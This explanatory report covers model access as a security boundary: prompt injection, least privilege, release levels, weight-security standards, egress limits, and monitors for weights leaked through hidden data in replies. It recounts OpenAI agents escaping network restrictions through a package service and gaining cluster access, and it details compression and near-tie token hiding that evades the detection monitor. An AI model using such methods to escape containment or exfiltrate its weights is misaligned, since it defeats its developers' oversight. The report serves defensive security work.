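# Model access as a security boundary: how controls on weights, APIs and tools shape what a deployed model can reach

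## What it means to treat access to a model as a security boundary

A security boundary is a point where a computer system checks whether a request may pass and can refuse it. Examples are a login page and the part of a phone's operating system that stops one app from reading another app's files. A deployed AI model has boundaries on inbound access, meaning who can use, query or copy the model, and on outbound access, meaning what data, systems and networks it can read or change. Only people who can reach a model can misuse it, and it can do harm only through what it connects to, so controls on both kinds of access largely determine how much damage a given model could do.

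### One request, from the customer to the database

When a customer asks an online shop's support assistant "Where is my order?", the shop's own software, called the harness, combines the message with the shop's standing instructions and a list of tools, which are operations the harness can carry out. It then sends the whole text to an API, an interface through which users send requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. The harness sends an API key with the text. The key is a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves to a system that a request is authorised.

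The provider's system checks the key and passes the text to an inference server, a machine that holds the model's weights in memory. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and one of Meta's larger published models has 405 billion of them. The server uses the weights to compute a reply to the text.

To answer the customer, the model needs the order record, so it replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "look up order 5512". The model cannot query the database directly. The harness reads the tool call, attaches a database credential that the shop issued, runs the query, appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the API. The model then replies with a sentence telling the customer that the parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday. A model that runs in a loop like this, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing, is an agent. *Systems Security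 Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent searches a user's recent emails for mentions of an event, retrieves the messages and saves a summary to a file.

Two credentials controlled access in the shop's exchange. The API key determined whether the shop could use the model (inbound access), and the database credential determined what the model's output could reach (outbound access).

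### Why a control on one side does not supply the other

Suppose the shop admits only logged-in customers to the chat, but the assistant also reads the support mailbox, which anyone can write to. A stranger's email may contain instructions, and the model may follow them, a problem known as prompt injection. The inbound control works as designed but doesn't prevent this, because the stranger needs no login or API key to send an email.

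Outbound controls, by contrast, limit what a model can reach but not who can obtain it or what it can write. The shop could remove every tool except order look-up from its assistant, but those limits apply only in the shop's harness. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights can run them in another harness with whatever tools they like. An approved user can also get harmful text, such as a well-written fraudulent letter, without the model using any tools.

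### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

The principles that security engineers now apply to AI agents come from the era of shared mainframes. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard compares something he knows with something the visitor possesses. The paper also lists eight design principles, two of which appear in nearly every discussion of AI agents.

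Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Under this rule, any shortcut that relies on a remembered approval is suspect, because the authority may have changed since.

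A third principle from Saltzer and Schroeder, fail-safe defaults, explains why engineers prefer an allowlist, which names what may pass and refuses everything else. A mistake in an allowlist usually blocks something legitimate and draws complaints, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They called their principles warnings rather than absolute rules, and pointed out that security is a negative requirement, because proving it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated.

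Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to older software, because nobody knows an agent's job in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a site where programmers manage code, and the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, with no access to anything else in the user's account. But nobody can specify those permissions until the user types the instruction, and the next instruction may call for different ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adapts the principle, saying that an agent's permissions should match its current task and change as the task changes, and that any increase should need explicit authorisation.

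The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a story, nearly true by Hardy's account, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler a licence to write files in its home directory, where the billing records were also kept. One day a user gave the name of the billing file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had this licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

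The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to keep them apart. He adds that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company, for a good reason, added the licence. His remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and carries the right to write to it. A user can then pass the compiler only rights that the user already has.

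A language model is a harder case than the compiler. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Database software can keep commands separate from data, which is how programmers fixed SQL injection. A language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He therefore advises designers to assume that some confusion will remain and to limit the damage it can do. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's content it is processing.

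### Reach as a graph

Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "domain" for the set of objects that a user or program can access directly. They also saw that a user may be able to reach other objects indirectly, by changing permissions. To answer the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?", one has to search along a path, checking whether O'Hara can open the file, then whether O'Hara can change the list of people who may open it, then whether O'Hara can change who controls that list, and so on.

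The same search works for a model. Draw a node for the model and for every data store, service and person around it. Draw an arrow from one node to another wherever the first has permission to read, change or instruct the second. The model's reach is then every node that some path of arrows leads to from the model:

R(m) = { v : a path of permissions runs from m to v }

A model's domain, in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, is only the set of nodes one arrow away. Its reach, R(m), includes every node it could affect if nothing along the way stopped it. Reach is therefore an upper limit, since a person on the path may refuse or a service may run its own check.

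The support assistant begins with three permissions.

| Permission | One arrow away | Further along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Read the support mailbox | Every message in it | Whatever a message unlocks, such as shared documents or accounts that send sign-in codes to that address |
| Query the order database | Order records | Whatever a record unlocks, such as a parcel that the carrier will redirect for anyone with the tracking number |
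| Fetch web pages | Any public web server | The people who run those servers and can read the address of each page requested |

Each time the model fetches a web page, it sends an address to someone else's server, and that address can contain data. With all three permissions, the model can therefore send order records to anyone who runs a website.

Now the shop adds a "send email" tool because staff are tired of copying the assistant's drafts into replies. The assistant can then reach customers, as intended. It can also reach the finance clerk, who pays refunds requested from the support address, and through the clerk, the shop's bank account. It can even stop deliveries, because the warehouse software cancels a shipment when it gets an email from support. Nobody decided to allow this. The warehouse rule dates from years earlier, when only employees could write from that address. A narrower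 tool, "reply to the customer in this conversation", would have served the purpose and kept the clerk, the bank account and the warehouse out of the assistant's reach.

Least privilege means removing every access path that the task does not need, and complete mediation means putting a check on every path that remains. A confused deputy is a component that can reach something the person instructing it cannot.

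### From fully closed to fully open

On the inbound side, the developer's largest decision is what to hand over. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) observes that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane calls this structured access, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to escape the use controls.

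Controls on how a model is used can be built into the model or into the procedures around it. A developer who wants to prevent a model's use for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients.

Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same result by publishing some parts of a model and withholding others. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the complete system. A developer also can't take information back once it is out, or stop its recipients from passing it on.

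There are intermediate steps between keeping everything private and publishing everything. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology think tank, builds on that work and lists seven.

| Level | What an outsider can do | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
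| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | No outside access exists |
| 1. Paper publication | Read about the model and, with enough skill, try to reproduce it | Nothing in the paper |
| 2. Query API | Send inputs and receive outputs, subject to filters and rate limits | Access, for one user or for all |
| 3. Modular API | Also study selected components or details of training | Access, for one user or for all |
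| 4. Gated download | Register, then run and adapt a copy on their own machines | The formal permission, though seldom the copy |
| 5. Non-gated download | Run and adapt a copy without registering | Very little |
| 6. Fully open | Take every component, weights included, and alter it freely | Nothing |

The important change comes between levels 3 and 4, where a copy of the model leaves the developer's servers. Registering recipients does little to keep that copy under the developer's control. Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers approved case by case, and Brammer notes that the weights leaked online one week after Meta began taking requests.

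A staged release of a model's weights delays the developer's loss of control, while an API avoids it. Even specialists sometimes miss this difference. Brammer offers OpenAI's GPT-2 as an example of structured access, because OpenAI released it in stages during 2019, from 124 million parameters up to 1.5 billion. Shevlane had already rejected that reading, correctly by his own definition, because OpenAI was giving out copies, smaller ones first, with no control over what people did with them.

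People who can download a model's weights cannot always afford to run it, however. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early 2025, running Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download, took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, even with the model stored at reduced precision. The processors cost about $200,000, not including servers. Through an API, the same model cost $5 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words), so the hosted service was easier for someone of ordinary means to misuse. Cost is less of a barrier when people rent processors or run smaller models. The paper mentions a small model derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 that ran on a personal computer.

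Shevlane agrees it is fair to worry that structured access leaves developers, who have products to sell, deciding who may do what with a model. He replies that publishing the weights gives each person freedom to use the model but no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies, rather than developers, could set the rules of access.

The gradient describes only inbound access. A level 0 model working inside its developer's own network may reach much more than a level 6 model on a disconnected laptop, which reaches almost nothing.

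### Whether a model's own refusals form a boundary

Developers train models to decline harmful requests and to ignore instructions planted in documents. The main dispute in this field is whether that training should count as a security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from institutions including Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes making the model itself robust as the dominant approach and argues that this is not enough on its own.

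There is a good case for relying on training. A permission rule can cap a refund at £50, but it cannot check whether a customer's story is true. Words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that formal policy languages cannot capture them. It also concedes that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside the model take engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness.

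Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training cannot build safe action into a model's weights at all. They accept refusal where the words themselves do the harm, as with defamation or instructions for wrongdoing. An action, in their view, goes too far when it exercises authority that the user did not grant. The text "delete user 7731" does not show whether the user granted that authority, so a model trained on text learns to react to suspicious wording instead. In tests they cite, a model trained to resist injected instructions carried out account deletions in 78% of attacks that avoided the usual trigger words. The same model without that training refused the deletion request they quote. They even see a case for removing defences of this kind.

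That conclusion goes further than the evidence because it assumes the model is never told what the user granted, and a deployer can state this in the prompt. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) compared trained and untrained versions of a model that received the same least-privilege rules. The trained version scored 34.12 points higher on completing tasks safely. Its ordinary task success also rose, so it had not become safer by doing less. Training can evidently teach a model to respect stated limits, but the paper also states that training cannot provide the enforcement guarantee of a permission gate.

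The missing guarantee matters because attackers can try repeatedly. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a guard that correctly denies 99% of unauthorised requests. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting through at least once. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) points out that if the tool is withheld instead, the chance of misusing it is zero, however the attack is worded. The paper describes withholding tools and training the model as complementary, since withholding limits the available actions and training addresses the risk that remains within them.

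The best argument against relying on outside checks is that they fail too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, had access to a shared service for fetching software packages that could itself send requests to the internet. The agents used it to get around their network restrictions, compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Some conclude that a capable enough agent will find a way out of any enclosure, which would leave its own conduct as the last protection. The paper argues that the incident was a failure of complete mediation, an unguarded path through a permitted service, and doesn't show that containment is hopeless. It acknowledges that building an enclosure without such paths is difficult and that nobody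 yet has a reliable way to write the right policy for an open-ended task. OpenAI had also switched off some of the model-level safeguards for these runs, so the incident is poor evidence about how well refusals would have worked.

Developers limit what a model can reach and also design the model to resist attacks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the agent's environment as the place to set "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach" and treats the model as a separate layer of defence. Anthropic says in its documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, that its models are designed to resist injected instructions, but it still recommends network controls that would block a transfer of customer data if a model followed such instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns responsibility for isolating an agent to whoever controls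 the product that people use.

The stricter use of the word "boundary" seems better. A refusal comes from the same model that the attacker's text is trying to manipulate, and when it fails, nothing else stops the request from reaching the mailbox. Refusals are also reliable only as long as other people don't have the weights. Brammer cites researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200.

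## Guarding the model weights

Every control on who can use the online shop's assistant depends on the weights staying on the provider's servers. The provider checks API keys, applies filters and closes accounts through software that surrounds the weights. Someone who steals a copy of the weights can run it without that software and choose its tools, network connections and safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

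In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND explains why a thief would target a model's weights. Training a leading model is expensive, with reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running a stolen one is cheap. The thief needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the weight file may reveal, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are, however, easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. They fill terabytes, while an engineer can memorise an architecture, and most people who work with a model need its answers rather than the file.

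Publishing a model's weights permanently gives up this control. RAND leaves published models out of its framework because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. Anyone who runs an open model can still restrict which tools and networks their own copy can use, but they can't restrict other people's copies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes how China has embraced open weights, which researchers say is closing the country's capability gap with the United States. Guarding weights therefore doesn't limit access to a growing group of capable models.

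### The routes a thief could take

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get closer to the weights. Most of these methods have worked in real attacks on other targets.

| Category | Vectors | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about |
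| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the data |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that hardware leaks |
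| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment that the developer buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing a member of staff |

Strong protection in one row does nothing for the others. A company with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

The experts also scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. Each score was a rough estimate of the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company. Eight vectors looked infeasible for the three weaker classes and feasible for at least one of the stronger two. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the danger from insiders. They disagreed most about what states can do, and the scores for the strongest attackers are informed guesses. RAND thinks it prudent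 to assume that the scores understate the threat, because the public never hears of most state operations.

### Five security levels

RAND defined one security level for each class of attacker. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the scale.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
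| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

The wording is weaker for SL5, where a developer need only be able to claim plausibly that the system would hold.

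RAND placed each control at the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers could feasibly use the attack vector it guards against. SL1 amounts to the security products an average technology company already has. By SL3, RAND expects developers to put the weights behind copy-resistant interfaces, which let staff and programs use a model but not read out the whole file. SL4 and SL5 must also defend against the eight vectors that only the strongest attackers can use.

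Anthropic's published ASL-3 standard, which it activated in 2025, is an example of protection in the middle of this range. It aims to keep weights from non-state attackers. The measures include two-party authorisation for sensitive access, control over what software runs on staff computers, formal procedures for changing systems, and limits on outbound bandwidth.

### Where developers stand in 2026

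Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reached SL4. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to a *Financial Times* report of 4 December summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

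Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact grade, but Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that it did not yet adequately protect models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4, and that no other leading developer did either. It also said that sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so Anthropic's account is consistent with a grade just below it.

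Developers' security seems to have changed little in a year and a half. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Attackers' tools have improved since then. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Breaking into a company can be the first step towards taking its weights.

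### What the draft SL5 standard asks for

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that drafts requirements for the top level. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls in ten families, written as additions to the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and targets 2028 or 2029. This first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers must plan these years ahead. The group does not expect anyone to adopt the full standard now, but it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to, which is possible only if suitable facilities already exist.

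Encrypting the stored weights isn't enough, because a processor has to read them to compute a reply. The draft asks for AI processors that keep their memory isolated and run only authorised code. According to the SL5 Task Force, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the computer's main processor for both functions, and manufacturers do not design for attackers with physical access to the machine. Current products also cannot prevent a "composition attack", in which someone extracts data by combining operations that are each permitted.

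The SL5 Task Force wants protection against models as well as people. Its draft treats the model as a possible insider, because a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or send out its own weights. Guarding the weights therefore also involves controlling the model's outbound access, since a model with broad access to its developer's network may be able to reach its own weight file.

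Thiergart says it is an open question whether a developer could serve customers at all at SL5. Other obstacles she describes are that US security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and engineers do not want to move to data centres in the desert.

### How an egress limit works

Most attacks on a company's secrets succeed with a few megabytes of egress (data leaving a protected environment), but stealing the weights requires moving terabytes. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt therefore proposed limiting how much data the cable out of a data centre can carry per day. A thief could not take the weights faster than that limit allows, even after taking over every computer inside.

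The developer cannot set the limit below what customers need, however. Let V be the volume of replies that the model produces per day, and let c be the fraction that remains after compression. The limit then has to be at least cV. Let S be the size of the weights and k the factor by which the thief can shrink them, so that the thief must send S/k. The shortest possible time for the theft, in days, is

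T = (S/k) / (cV)

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts the size of a leading model at about 1 TB and OpenAI's text output at about 1 TB per day. The output figure is a rough guess, scaled up from the volume at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

| Case | Calculation | Time to take the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | (1 TB) / (1 TB per day) | 1 day |
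| Replies compressed to a tenth (c = 0.1) | (1 TB) / (0.1 TB per day) | 10 days |
| Thief also shrinks the weights 16 times (k = 16) | (0.0625 TB) / (0.1 TB per day) | 15 hours |
| Thief shrinks them 100 times (k = 100) | (0.01 TB) / (0.1 TB per day) | 2.4 hours |

Even 15 hours is much better than no limit. A single 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry 1 TB in 80 seconds, long before anyone could respond.

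T is the time the theft would take if the thief used the whole allowance, leaving no room for customers' replies. A thief who could divert only a tenth of it unnoticed would need ten times as long. But a real limit needs headroom for busy hours. If the limit were twice the average traffic, a thief could use the spare half and finish in time T without delaying most customers.

Compression requires some rearrangement of the data centre. Greenblatt suggests an inner part that holds the valuable model and an outer part that communicates with customers, with both holding a copy of a weaker model whose loss the developer could tolerate. The valuable model generates a reply, and the inner part encodes only how it differs from the weaker model's predictions. The outer part uses its own copy of the weaker model to decode the reply. Customers' prompts, and any drafts or intermediate reasoning that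 customers don't see, never have to be sent outwards.

Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave the plan about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. Anthropic has since adopted outbound bandwidth limits as part of ASL-3 and uses them to spot and block unusual traffic. It expects the limits to become low enough "over time" that taking the weights undetected would be very difficult, but they were not yet that low when it announced the measure.

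### How far replies can be compressed

The value of c comes from Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues' *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). They used arithmetic coding, which gives shorter codes to text that a model predicts better. Mistral-7B, a small open model, made the predictions. They tested the method on real conversations between people and chatbots, which they sorted by topic before choosing ten topics.

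The plain model reduced the text to 0.18 of its original size on average. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each topic, and the matching adapter reduced the text to 0.09. Software that chose an adapter from the customer's prompt alone picked the right topic only 55% of the time but still reached 0.10, because even the wrong adapters helped. On a second set of conversations, the matching adapters reached 0.10. With S and V at 1 TB, going from 0.18 to 0.09 lengthens the theft from under 6 days to about 11.

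These ratios are good evidence for ordinary chat but weaker evidence for everything else models now output, such as images. The method is also fragile, because both ends must compute exactly the same predictions and processors often round slightly differently. One small mismatch can garble the rest of a reply.

The same researchers tried a much more extreme scheme, in which only ten bits have to leave the protected area. A small model answers a question, asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about its answer, and revises the answer after getting the replies. Depending on the test, the small model corrected its answers to between 7% and 72% of the questions that it had got wrong and the large model had got right. However, the large model was given the correct answers to use in its replies, which a deployed model would not have. On the easier tests, the small model did almost as well when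 it answered its own yes-or-no questions. The scheme is far from able to replace ordinary replies.

### How far weights can be compressed

A thief can compress a model's weights much more roughly than a developer can, because the thief doesn't need the compressed weights to run quickly and can spend weeks repairing a damaged copy. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They grouped similar pieces of a model's weights, stored one representative for each group, and repaired the rebuilt model with further training.

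Their main test used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. They cut its weights from 16 bits each to 1.15, then trained the result on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of what the original had needed. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 56.5% for the original. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, close to guessing, so the compressed file had kept most of the original model's knowledge.

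The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold. The repaired model was also noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse after a much shorter repair. Its exam score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight, about 7-fold compression.

Claims of 100-fold compression or more have weaker support. Brown and colleagues found that they could compress Llama-3-70B 160-fold while keeping the rebuilt weights close to the originals. They didn't test whether the rebuilt model still worked, and nobody has shown a working copy at 100-fold compression. Larger models seemed easier to compress, so a thief might be able to compress a leading model further than the results on these smaller models suggest.

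The file size S and the compression factor k must also assume the same starting precision. Developers often serve models at 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of 16. If the 1 TB file already uses 8 bits, compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight shrinks it by a factor of only about 7, and the theft takes around 34 hours instead of 15.

### When traffic grows faster than weights

The main objection to egress limits is that output volume (V) is growing much faster than the size of the weights (S). A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* notes that Google's monthly volume doubled from about 500 trillion tokens to 1 quadrillion between May and July 2025. By comparison, Elon Musk has said that the next version of his company's Grok model will have 6 trillion parameters, up from 3 trillion. The commenter estimates that a large data centre outputs 1 to 10 TB per day and holds 1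 to 10 TB of weights. The time needed to exfiltrate the weights (T) could then range from 2.4 hours to 10 days before any compression.

In its most ambitious form, Greenblatt's idea assumes that all the replies a model produces over its life would take up less space than its weights. He reasoned that a company with enough demand to exceed that limit would do better to train a larger model. But this form of the idea fails for a model with 1 TB of weights that produces 1 TB of replies a day, because even compressed to a tenth of their size, the replies would pass 1 TB after ten days.

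Spreading the traffic over ten data centres allows a lower traffic limit at each. This helps only if the thief controls just one of them, because a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the weights file from each.

The reply to this objection is that a limit only has to give the defenders time to notice. Fifteen hours is enough if the security team can detect a large diversion of traffic and cut the connection within an hour, but even ten days is too short without monitoring. The objection is also weaker for a developer's newest models, which may have few outside users. Greenblatt suggests that staff who use such a model heavily should work on computers beside the data centre, so that their traffic does not pass through the limited connection.

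An egress limit does not help when an intruder runs the model on the developer's own machines instead of stealing the weights. Greenblatt thinks this would probably be much less serious than theft but could still do great harm.

### Leaks hidden in ordinary replies

A patient thief would try to avoid the surge in traffic. A thief who controls the server can hide data in normal-looking replies by choosing between words that fit equally well, then collect the replies through customer accounts.

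Brown and colleagues estimated how long it would take to steal the weights of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model by hiding them in its output. They assumed 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, with a tenth of the output carrying hidden data and a 0.1% chance of discovery each day. The full weights would take 6,000 days, with a 0.25% chance of finishing undetected. Compressed 32 times, the weights would take about 188 days, with an 83% chance of success. If each account also received one image a day, the time would fall to less than four days. The estimate favors the thief in one respect, because the daily chance of discovery does not rise with the amount stolen.

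A developer can look for such leaks by running the same prompt on a second, trusted server. A model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the developer can fix. With the same seed, both servers should choose the same tokens, but a hacked server must sometimes choose different ones to hide data in its replies. Checking a reply takes less computing time than generating it, because the trusted server can process the finished reply in one pass.

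Rinberg and colleagues built such a check in 2025. On the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the information that a thief could hide to less than 0.5%, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

However, even honest servers do not match perfectly, because a tiny rounding difference can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens from honest servers running four open models. They also tested the 2025 check as an alarm that went off at the first token it classed as dangerous. It went off on every or nearly every honest stream of replies and missed one of the two attacks completely. The 2025 paper had left open how to combine evidence from many replies, and this result shows that the simplest way of using the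 check fails.

Their own monitor keeps a running score M, which starts at 1 and changes after each reply:

M → M × (1 + λ(A − q))

Here A is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. A mismatch counts as suspicious when the two leading tokens were too far apart for rounding to be a likely cause. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain such a mismatch, and λ sets the size of each step. On honest traffic the multiplier averages at most 1, so M does not tend to grow. The full method averages seven of these scores, each with a different threshold for suspicion, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. As long as the traffic resembles the honest sample used for calibration, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

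The monitor caught every simulated attack by a thief who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies, with no false alarms. A thief who knew the seed could hide data only in near-ties, where mismatches also occur without an attack. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor caught none of these attacks within 250 replies, even when each token carried 0.03 bits of stolen data.

Stealing weights this way is very slow. At two bytes per token, a thief who controlled all of the 1 TB of daily replies would need about 526 days to send out 1 TB of weights. Compressing the weights to a sixteenth of their size first would cut this to 33 days. Longer monitoring might catch the leak before then, but the experiments stopped at 250 replies.

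### Tracing a stolen copy

Forensic watermarks can help an owner trace a stolen copy to its source, such as a particular data centre, and can support a lawsuit, but they do not recover the weights. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message, recording a time and a server, in small changes to one layer of a model's weights. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read the whole message after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. However, the theft method they describe includes 1 billion tokens of repair training, and they did not test whether the mark survives deliberate attempts to erase it.

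They found less promise in two ways of making theft harder. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. The other was to keep rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. A thief can undo much of the rearrangement, although rebuilding a whole model proved much harder than rebuilding a single layer.

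### Secrets too small for a limit

Egress limits and slow-leak detection work best when the file is large. A company that runs an open model with its own private adapter may have only 100 MB to protect. If the egress limit allows the 1 GB of output its staff need each day, a thief could take the adapter in 2.4 hours. Even a few lines of code or a short conversation may be enough to pass on a research method that took months to find.

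*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to secrets of this kind. It lists 44 attack vectors and five levels of protection. The two lowest levels rely on normal company security. The third adds formal classification of secrets, programmes to detect disloyal staff, and separated networks. The top two may require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

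Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means splitting knowledge up so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. Thiergart had argued a year earlier that AI companies could not adopt the extreme version used in US government programmes without slowing their research too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect the higher levels to restrict ordinary research substantially, and they leave each company to decide which of its secrets justify those restrictions.

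## What can be copied through an API

A company can keep its weights on well-guarded servers and still lose much of their value, because it sells the model's answers. Someone who collects enough answers can calculate some of the weights or train another model to answer in the same way. The provider can slow this down and choose its customers, but it can't rule out copying without withholding useful answers.

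### What an API checks and what it returns

When the online shop's harness sends a customer's question to the provider, the provider can check the API key, the account behind it, the rate of requests, the region they come from and their content. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how intermediaries help people get round these checks.

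| Check | What the provider examines | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Whether the key is valid | Someone may have stolen or resold it |
| Account | Email, payment method, billing address, age of the account | Resellers open accounts with false identities |
| Rate | How much the account sends | A large customer can spread its requests over many accounts |
| Region | Where the request appears to come from | A proxy in a permitted country can forward it |
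| Content | What the prompt asks for and what the reply contains | A single prompt can look like ordinary work |

A reseller can disguise everything about a request except the prompt, which the model has to process. But the company that sees the prompt may not be the model's developer. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs and outputs with the developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter can send requests under their own key, so the developer sees the prompt but not who wrote it.

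If the request passes, the API returns the model's reply. Some APIs also return the probability the model assigned to each token, and some return a summary of the model's reasoning. Customers use these extras to find faults in their own products, but the extras also give a copier more information per request.

### Recovering weights from probabilities

In 2024, probabilities gave away part of several commercial models. To choose the next token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 50,000 entries or more. The final layer produces these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, h, by a table of weights, W:

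z = Wh

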